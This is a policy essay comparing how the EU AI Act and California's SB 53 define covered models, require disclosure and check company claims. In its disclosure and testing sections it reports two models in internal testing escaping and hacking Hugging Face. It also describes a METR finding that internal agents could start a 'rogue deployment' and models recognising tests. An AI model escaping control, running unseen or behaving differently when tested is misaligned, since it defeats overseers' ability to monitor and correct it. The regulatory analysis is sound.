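Developers keep getting the same capability from less compute by improving data, model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>25</sup> by early 2028. After two years it would take less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the European line too.

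The answer depends heavily on the rate. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take almost four and a half years. Recent data make such a slow rate hard to believe. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text after pretraining has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of that may come from extra compute, so it is not a clean measure of efficiency.

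But the sixfold figure may overstate how quickly smaller training runs catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only in large runs and do little, or even cause harm, in small ones. A developer working at 10<sup>25</sup> operations may therefore gain less than the average. Fifteen months is a rough estimate, but a legislature that revises its compute threshold every five years will almost certainly be too slow.

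An outdated threshold also covers models that it shouldn't. As chips get cheaper, more companies can pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations with models that are no longer close to the frontier. Reason Foundation points out that a fixed threshold would keep flagging older, inefficient models while missing newer ones that are just as powerful.

### Frontier models below California's line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since shown that the problem is no longer hypothetical. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, stated on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning,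 so it does not leave out the compute used in that later stage of training.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model passed the threshold, and a developer qualifies once it starts training one such model. Anthropic would also count as large, since its revenue is far above $500 million. It would then have to publish a safety framework and follow the law's whistleblower rules.

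The other duties mostly apply to particular models. An analysis for the California Assembly separates the developer's framework from the transparency report, which SB 53 requires for each new or substantially modified frontier model that a developer releases. The incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use also concern only frontier models, and even the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. The whistleblower rules protect warnings about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk from a frontier model, so they may not protect an employee who warns about a smaller one.

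Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, a year later, a better one from scratch with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The older model makes the company a large frontier developer. But SB 53 requires no transparency report for the newer model, and no incident report if the company loses control of it and someone is hurt. The company could choose to write its framework to cover both models, and might then have to follow it for both, because the law penalises developers that break their own frameworks.

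The result changes if the company makes the newer model by training the older one further, because California adds the new compute to the old. It probably doesn't change if the newer model learns from the older one's answers, a technique called distillation, because California's SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used to train the older model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final New York law and the Illinois law share California's definition, so both will probably have the same gap.

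The EU's lower threshold should cover more of these models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be outside California's definition but inside the EU's presumption. It is unclear how many Claude models are in that range, since Kaplan wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>. The Commission could still designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> if officials or the scientific panel noticed it.

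Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Replying to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the Opus 4 models had started at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Nesov now thinks that several of them fall below the threshold and guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. A regulator that relied on published estimates would also have overestimated the compute, and might have expected companies to file reports that the law did not require.

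### Regulating the company

Many of the practices that regulators care about are company-wide rather than specific to a single model. A developer uses one security team to protect its weights from theft, and its managers decide how much testing each release gets. Lawmakers could therefore choose which companies to regulate and apply the duties to all their capable models. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Under such a law, a big developer that trained models more efficiently would still be covered as long as its spending stayed above the thresholds.

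A test based on spending would miss some dangerous models. A small team can download a powerful model whose weights are public and fine-tune it for cyberattacks for far less than $100 million. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, unless the law adds affiliates together as California does for revenue. The test would also cover a big company's harmless models, such as spelling correctors, and requiring catastrophic-risk reports for those would waste the time of the company and of the reports' readers.

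California could combine the two methods. It could keep the compute threshold for deciding who is a frontier developer, then apply the model duties to any of that developer's models that exceeds a lower compute threshold or matches its best earlier model on agreed tests. This would close most of the gap shown in Kaplan's figures. It would not cover a new company whose first model is dangerous but uses too little compute to reach the developer threshold.

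### Testing capability directly

Legislators care about what a model can do, so a capability test is the most direct trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their success. Some developers' safety frameworks already name the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

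A capability test is a far better indicator of danger than an operation count. But it is slow and expensive, covers one danger at a time, and requires a trained model. It is also easy to fail on purpose. Companies normally want high scores, but a company that can escape regulation with a low score has a reason to test without the best prompts and tools, or to give the evaluators too little time. A law that used capability tests to decide coverage would need outside testers from the start.

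Ordinary benchmarks are cheaper to run, but they become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so correct answers alone can't earn a model much more than 93 per cent. A legal threshold of 85 per cent would have identified the frontier models in 2023, but it would distinguish very little today because frontier models all score near the achievable maximum.

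An index can avoid this by combining many benchmarks and adding harder ones as models reach the top scores on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Each model gets a single score, even if it has not taken every test. This is probably the best available summary of general capability, but the choice of benchmarks affects the score. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group's work, Anthropic built its own version with mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If regulators used the index to decide who had to comply, developers would dispute its benchmarks. A general score can also miss a narrow danger, such as a model that is mediocre at most things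 but excellent at designing toxins.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers instead use pretraining loss as the common measure for comparing their models (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (*e* raised to the power of the loss, if the logarithm is natural).

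Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to set shared limits on development, but lawmakers could also use it to decide which models to cover. Its main appeal is that it doesn't become outdated as training becomes more efficient, as a compute threshold does. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its model could fall below a compute threshold even though its loss is unchanged.

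Loss per token is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The one that divides the page into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and the one that divides it into 1,300 scores 0.77. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could prepare such a set fairly easily.

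Kaplan's objections are more serious. Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of a model's practical ability. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Companies could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train, then move fast once it was lifted. This last objection matters less for a coverage rule, which would not stop anyone from training.

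Pretraining loss misses large capability gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator tracking only pretraining loss would have seen little progress at OpenAI through most of the period in which its models learned to reason at length and work as agents.

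Companies could also make a model's loss look worse than it should. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as changing the training objective or splitting text into tokens in an odd way, would be hard to tell from ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a wider set of measures. It makes sense as a second indicator alongside compute, but it is too incomplete to decide coverage by itself.

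### Compute as a first filter

Before training starts, a developer can work out from its plans how much compute it will use, so the EU can require a provider to give notice as soon as it knows a model will pass the compute threshold. Loss, benchmarks and capability tests all require a model that is at least partly trained, and the company's staff may already be using it by the time the results are in. Compute also leaves records in chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills, which would be harder for a company to falsify than a test score.

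According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider these qualities when it recommends new definitions: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Kaplan's remark about mistaken public estimates weakens the last point, because outsiders can verify compute only if they can see the records.

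*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. This is the right approach to compute, because a crude filter is acceptable if its mistakes are easy to correct. The EU's design allows correction in both directions, through rebuttal and designation. SB 53's lack of a quick remedy for models misclassified by compute is a greater weakness than its choice of compute as the metric.

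A cruder filter should also be set lower, because it is easier to release a harmless model from the tier than to discover a dangerous one outside it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. He says this is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's figures suggest that some leading models use far less than Sacks assumes. The burden is also easy to exaggerate. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can spend this on one training run can afford to notify an authority. It may not be able to afford a yearly audit, but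 a revenue threshold can exempt it from the heaviest duties.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and yearly after that. The department could propose a lower compute threshold, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering it to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would offset only about 15 months of gains. A power to designate individual models would remain effective for longer.

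## Making companies disclose what they know

Once a law covers a model, the developer must disclose how it trained the model, what its tests found and how it plans to limit the dangers. European law has developers give most of this information to officials in confidence. California makes developers publish more of it but largely lets them decide what to include. In both places, companies write the documents about themselves, so the documents help an overseer only if someone competent reads them and can act on the contents.

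### Confidential files in Europe

According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities see this documentation only if they ask. The provider must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models with public weights need not produce the documentation for officials or other companies, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

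artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets four further duties for providers in the systemic-risk tier. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties go beyond disclosure, because a provider that finds a systemic risk has to reduce it. But Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain.

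The Code of Practice of 2025 supplies some of this detail. Until European standards are ready, providers may sign and follow it to show that they meet their duties. Those that don't sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory in the systemic-risk tier sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model and how the provider assessed and reduced its risks. Officials therefore get the report even if they don't know they need it. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also recognises that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", a standard that rises as the best companies improve. Signatories are still the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

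Outsiders see much less. LexBlog's summary of the Code lists a commitment to publish shortened versions of the safety framework and the model reports, but only "as necessary". Outside researchers usually can't find out whether a model report was any good, or whether the AI Office questioned it rigorously. The AI Office also had little means of insisting on answers in the first year. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

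### Public documents in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year.

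Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

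A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time no transparency report is due. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, after two models in internal testing escaped and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure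 rule.

| Document | Source of the duty | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on abilities and limits | AI Act, Article 53 | Companies that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | The public |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Code of Practice | AI Office; the public gets a summary only as necessary |
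| Safety framework | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services |

Developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the law should not require companies to disclose such material at all. They also called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them. The security worry is reasonable, because an exact account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker. But it mainly supports sending such details to a few officials in confidence,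 and the law already requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need to know.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California as more aggressive than the EU on transparency because companies must post their safety frameworks publicly. That is true of transparency to outsiders, but the EU's AI Office probably learns more about each model than any Californian official does, since companies don't have to give California a confidential report on a released model alongside the public one.

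### The theory behind disclosure

The slogan for California's approach, "trust but verify", comes from Bommasani and colleagues' June 2025 report for Governor Newsom. The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they know the technology best, but makes them disclose those practices so that others can check them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds the same approach in New York's RAISE Act.

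One purpose of disclosure is to collect evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets lawmakers see which practices companies use and which ones fail, so a later law can require the good ones. The other purpose is accountability. The Assembly committee notes in its analysis that tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. A developer that has to summarise its risk assessments at each release will find it harder to hide what it knows, at least about risks it has chosen to assess.

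A restaurant's hygiene rating shows what makes disclosure change conduct. An inspector has visited the kitchen, so the rating is probably true. Every restaurant is rated on the same scale, so diners can compare them. Anyone can understand the rating, and diners who dislike a low one can eat somewhere else, which costs the owner money. If any of these conditions is missing, the owner has much less reason to clean the kitchen.

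Frontier AI disclosures are hard to verify, compare and act on. Companies assess their own systems, although SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Each developer also chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two reports may have no measure in common. The EU has better tools for making reports comparable, since the Commission can prescribe how providers measure and calculate some of the figures in their technical documentation. Few people outside the companies can judge whether a biological-risk test was hard enough. Customers who want a good coding assistant are unlikely to switch because of a weak disclosure about biological risk, so any consequences for the company have to come from regulators, investors or the press.

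Evidence also has to reach the people who write the next law, and SB 53 does little to ensure this for companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, and from January 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly findings about incidents. Neither provision mentions the internal-use summaries. Under the law, the office does not have to review these summaries, although it must review every incident report that a developer files. Legislators could therefore revise SB 53 without learning what companies had told the state about their most advanced unreleased models.

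### What companies have promised so far

The most detailed study of safety frameworks came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

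A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve companies had already committed to on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would earn 75 per cent but the median company earned 20. This is more useful than the ranking because a commitment that a competitor has already made is harder to dismiss than a comparison with nuclear power, which a company can call premature.

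The low scores come largely from vague wording. Frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

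The study scores what companies wrote, so a careless company with a precise document can score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same people at SaferAI, which ran the study. But the finding about vague language does not depend on the benchmark, because nobody can check whether a company kept a promise to do something "as appropriate".

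In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, covering topics such as training data, computing resources, safety practices and the effects of models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek may explain part of the fall, so it doesn't prove that each developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list, though its models are not among the most capable and rivals have less to gain from its secrets.

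Companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. SB 53 doesn't require them to include any of these in a transparency report. The EU requires companies to disclose information about training, but they only have to publish a summary of the training content. The rest goes to officials and to companies that build on the model. The laws in force may therefore do little to raise scores on the index, even if every company complies.

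### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City has tried disclosure on a larger group of companies. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year for race and sex bias, post the results, and notify candidates. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning threshold in American discrimination cases.

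For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and which lets employers judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or uses no such tool. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair or that employers with bad results didn't publish them.

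The city's enforcement did little to help. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had reviewed. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, while the department had found only one.

A missing report is also hard to interpret for frontier models, because SB 53's transparency reports don't have to state training compute. If a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its training compute makes efficient training quite a plausible explanation. Requiring large developers to declare which of their models are covered, and why, would remove most of this ambiguity with little extra work. The Comptroller's findings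 also apply here, since an authority that checks compliance only lightly can miss most violations.

Companies covered by California's SB 53 probably won't have the very low publication rate seen with New York City's hiring audits. New York City has thousands of employers, many of which buy their hiring software and have little expertise in it. SB 53 applies to perhaps five to eight companies, by Brookings' count, and journalists and researchers examine every major release. Most of these companies published safety documents before any law required it. California is therefore more likely to get documents that reveal little than to find documents missing. Hiring audits include a standard number that a court or a rejected applicant can use, but there is no agreed equivalent for the risk that a model helps to make a weapon.

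### Enforcing a promise the company wrote

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a company could lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the company discovered a serious risk in a model already on sale, the law would not require it to reduce that risk unless its own framework did. ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, which also barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final New York law follows California's instead.

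ARI also objects that nobody routinely checks compliance. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so California's Attorney General must rely on news reports, tips and suspicion. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

Supporters reply that detailed rules would soon be outdated, and that disclosure laws make voluntary promises binding, a benefit that AEI's report stresses. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic added that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. This is a serious argument, because a company that is alone in publishing bad test results suffers embarrassment that its competitors avoid.

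The reply about flexibility is persuasive, but the one about binding promises depends on how precise the promises are. Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model that raises novices' success in a simulated weapons task by 20 percentage points until outside testers approve the safeguards. Another's framework allows it to "consider additional measures as appropriate". If both release the same dangerous model without outside testing, only the first has violated its framework. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague language before the law applied, and note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

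The careful developer could also change its mind. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI sees this as an easy way to discard a commitment. Having to give reasons does make it harder to drop a commitment quietly, and a weak justification may cause trouble with customers, staff or legislators. But for up to a month, the public could be reading a framework that the company no longer follows.

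California could reduce these problems without prescribing particular tests by requiring every framework to state a measurable threshold, name the person who decides whether a model has reached it, and specify what happens next. Companies would still choose the threshold, but outsiders could compare their choices and the Attorney General could tell when a company had broken its commitments. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

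### Employees who know more than the documents

Staff can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee each month on what they have done about the warning, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

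These protections are strong but cover few people. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who comes across a dangerous result while fixing a training run probably doesn't qualify. Late amendments removed contractors, which leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected too. Winshell (2025) criticises this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

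California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to violate its own framework, so the general law protects the programmer if she reports such a violation, but does not clearly protect her if she reports a danger that doesn't violate the framework. Vague frameworks therefore weaken the position of both whistleblowers and the Attorney General.

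SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law. They have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which applies to any foundation model, not only frontier models. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore warn about a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even though the company does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Such models have become capable enough that this may be one of the law's more useful provisions.

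European whistleblower protection covers more people, including contractors, trainees and former staff. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects reports of unlawful conduct, so someone who reports a danger still has to connect it to a duty in the Act. Article 55's broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks should make that easier than it is under a framework the company wrote itself. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, where the directive is unlikely to protect them from being fired.

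## Checking what companies say

Whistleblowers sometimes expose false safety claims, but an authority can't rely on them. It needs a routine way to check companies' claims, such as the claim that a model gives a novice no real help with a biological weapon. The available checks differ in who carries them out and how much the checker can see. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

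| Check | What the checker sees | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Everything the company has | EU law requires it for most high-risk systems; the American state laws rely on it |
| Self-assessment against a harmonised standard | The same, with a shared yardstick | EU law permits it and presumes that a system meeting the standard complies |
| Review by an outside body | Documents, procedures and some test results | EU law requires it for high-risk regulated products and some biometric systems; Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028; California and New York leave it to the company |
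| Outside testing through the ordinary interface | The model's answers | The AI Office can demand it; the state laws give no authority this power |
| Outside testing with access to internals and staff | Unreleased models, training records, code, employees' explanations | The AI Office can demand technical access, including source code |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Much of what staff see from day to day | None of these laws requires it; Anthropic and OpenAI have started it voluntarily |

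The order is rough, because an auditor who reads files the company selects may learn less than a tester with a customer account.

### Self-assessment and the missing standards

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems on the Annex III list will carry out their own conformity assessment, a procedure called internal control. The software firm with the CV-ranking tool would check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It would also confirm that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation, then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. Nobody outside the firm has to read the documentation before the tool goes on sale.

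Smuha and Yeung trace this procedure to a 2020 Commission White Paper, which proposed to treat AI much like toys, radio equipment and fertilisers. One weakness of the comparison is that, while a kettle that is safe in one kitchen is safe in the next, a hiring tool's errors depend on who applies and what managers do with the scores.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, specifications that the Commission has adopted instead. Otherwise they must have the system assessed by a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

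Harmonised standards are technical documents that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the duties it covers. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first public comment period on a draft, which covered quality management, began only in October 2025, and the lack of standards helped delay the high-risk rules.

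Without a standard to follow, a biometrics company would need an outside assessor, while the CV firm would still assess itself, with no agreed measure of success. Finishing the standards will therefore give the CV firm something to measure itself against, but will also let more biometrics companies avoid outside assessment.

National authorities can check the results later. They can demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if the other evidence is not enough. But they first have to pick the right product out of thousands.

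### What outsiders can find with more access

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

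Reviewers can find mistakes like these by reading documents. Testing the model can show whether the underlying claim is true, but how much it shows depends on the tester's access. Through the ordinary interface, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. If the model doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to answer or a safety filter has blocked the answer. With deeper access, the tester can switch off the filter, fine-tune the model, compare versions from different stages of training, and ask the engineers about odd results.

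She can also test models that the public has never seen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the group used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The group could not have done this investigation with customer accounts. It concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

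Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the right to test general-purpose models. The office can use it when a provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. This is the strongest checking power in any of these laws. However, Article 92 doesn't mention interviewing staff, and the office needs enough specialists to use the power.

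The Code of Practice also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models in the systemic-risk tier. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

California's SB 53 gives no official a comparable right to test. A large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could truthfully report that it used none. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment. That conclusion is too mild, given that the policy's slogan includes the word "verify".

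### What a clean test result proves

Even a tester with excellent access can try only a small share of the things users will do. Suppose that a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

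The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. If people use the model a million times a day, up to 10,000 daily failures would still be consistent with the test. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't establish that from 300 trials. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, they would need three million clean trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

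This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write ten tasks and rephrase each one thirty times, they have 300 results but perhaps only ten independent trials, for which the bound is about 26 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure, which is difficult when the output is a thousand lines of code.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test resembles real use. Suppose one in a hundred real uses is a long task in which the model has access to a company's passwords, and the model fails half of these tasks. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If the test includes no such tasks, a million more trials without a failure would not reveal the problem. Much smaller differences can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which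 minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI in which this awareness affected the models' behavior.

Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose inputs at random. If a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of attempts, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. So a failure rate that is tolerable for spelling mistakes can be useless as evidence that a safeguard prevents deliberate misuse.

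### A proposal to certify failure rates

An authority can't work out from the statistics how many failures are too many. Levy and Perl, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that no major framework sets that limit either. The AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for risk to be acceptable or managed, but none gives a number. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour for critical functions such as flight control.

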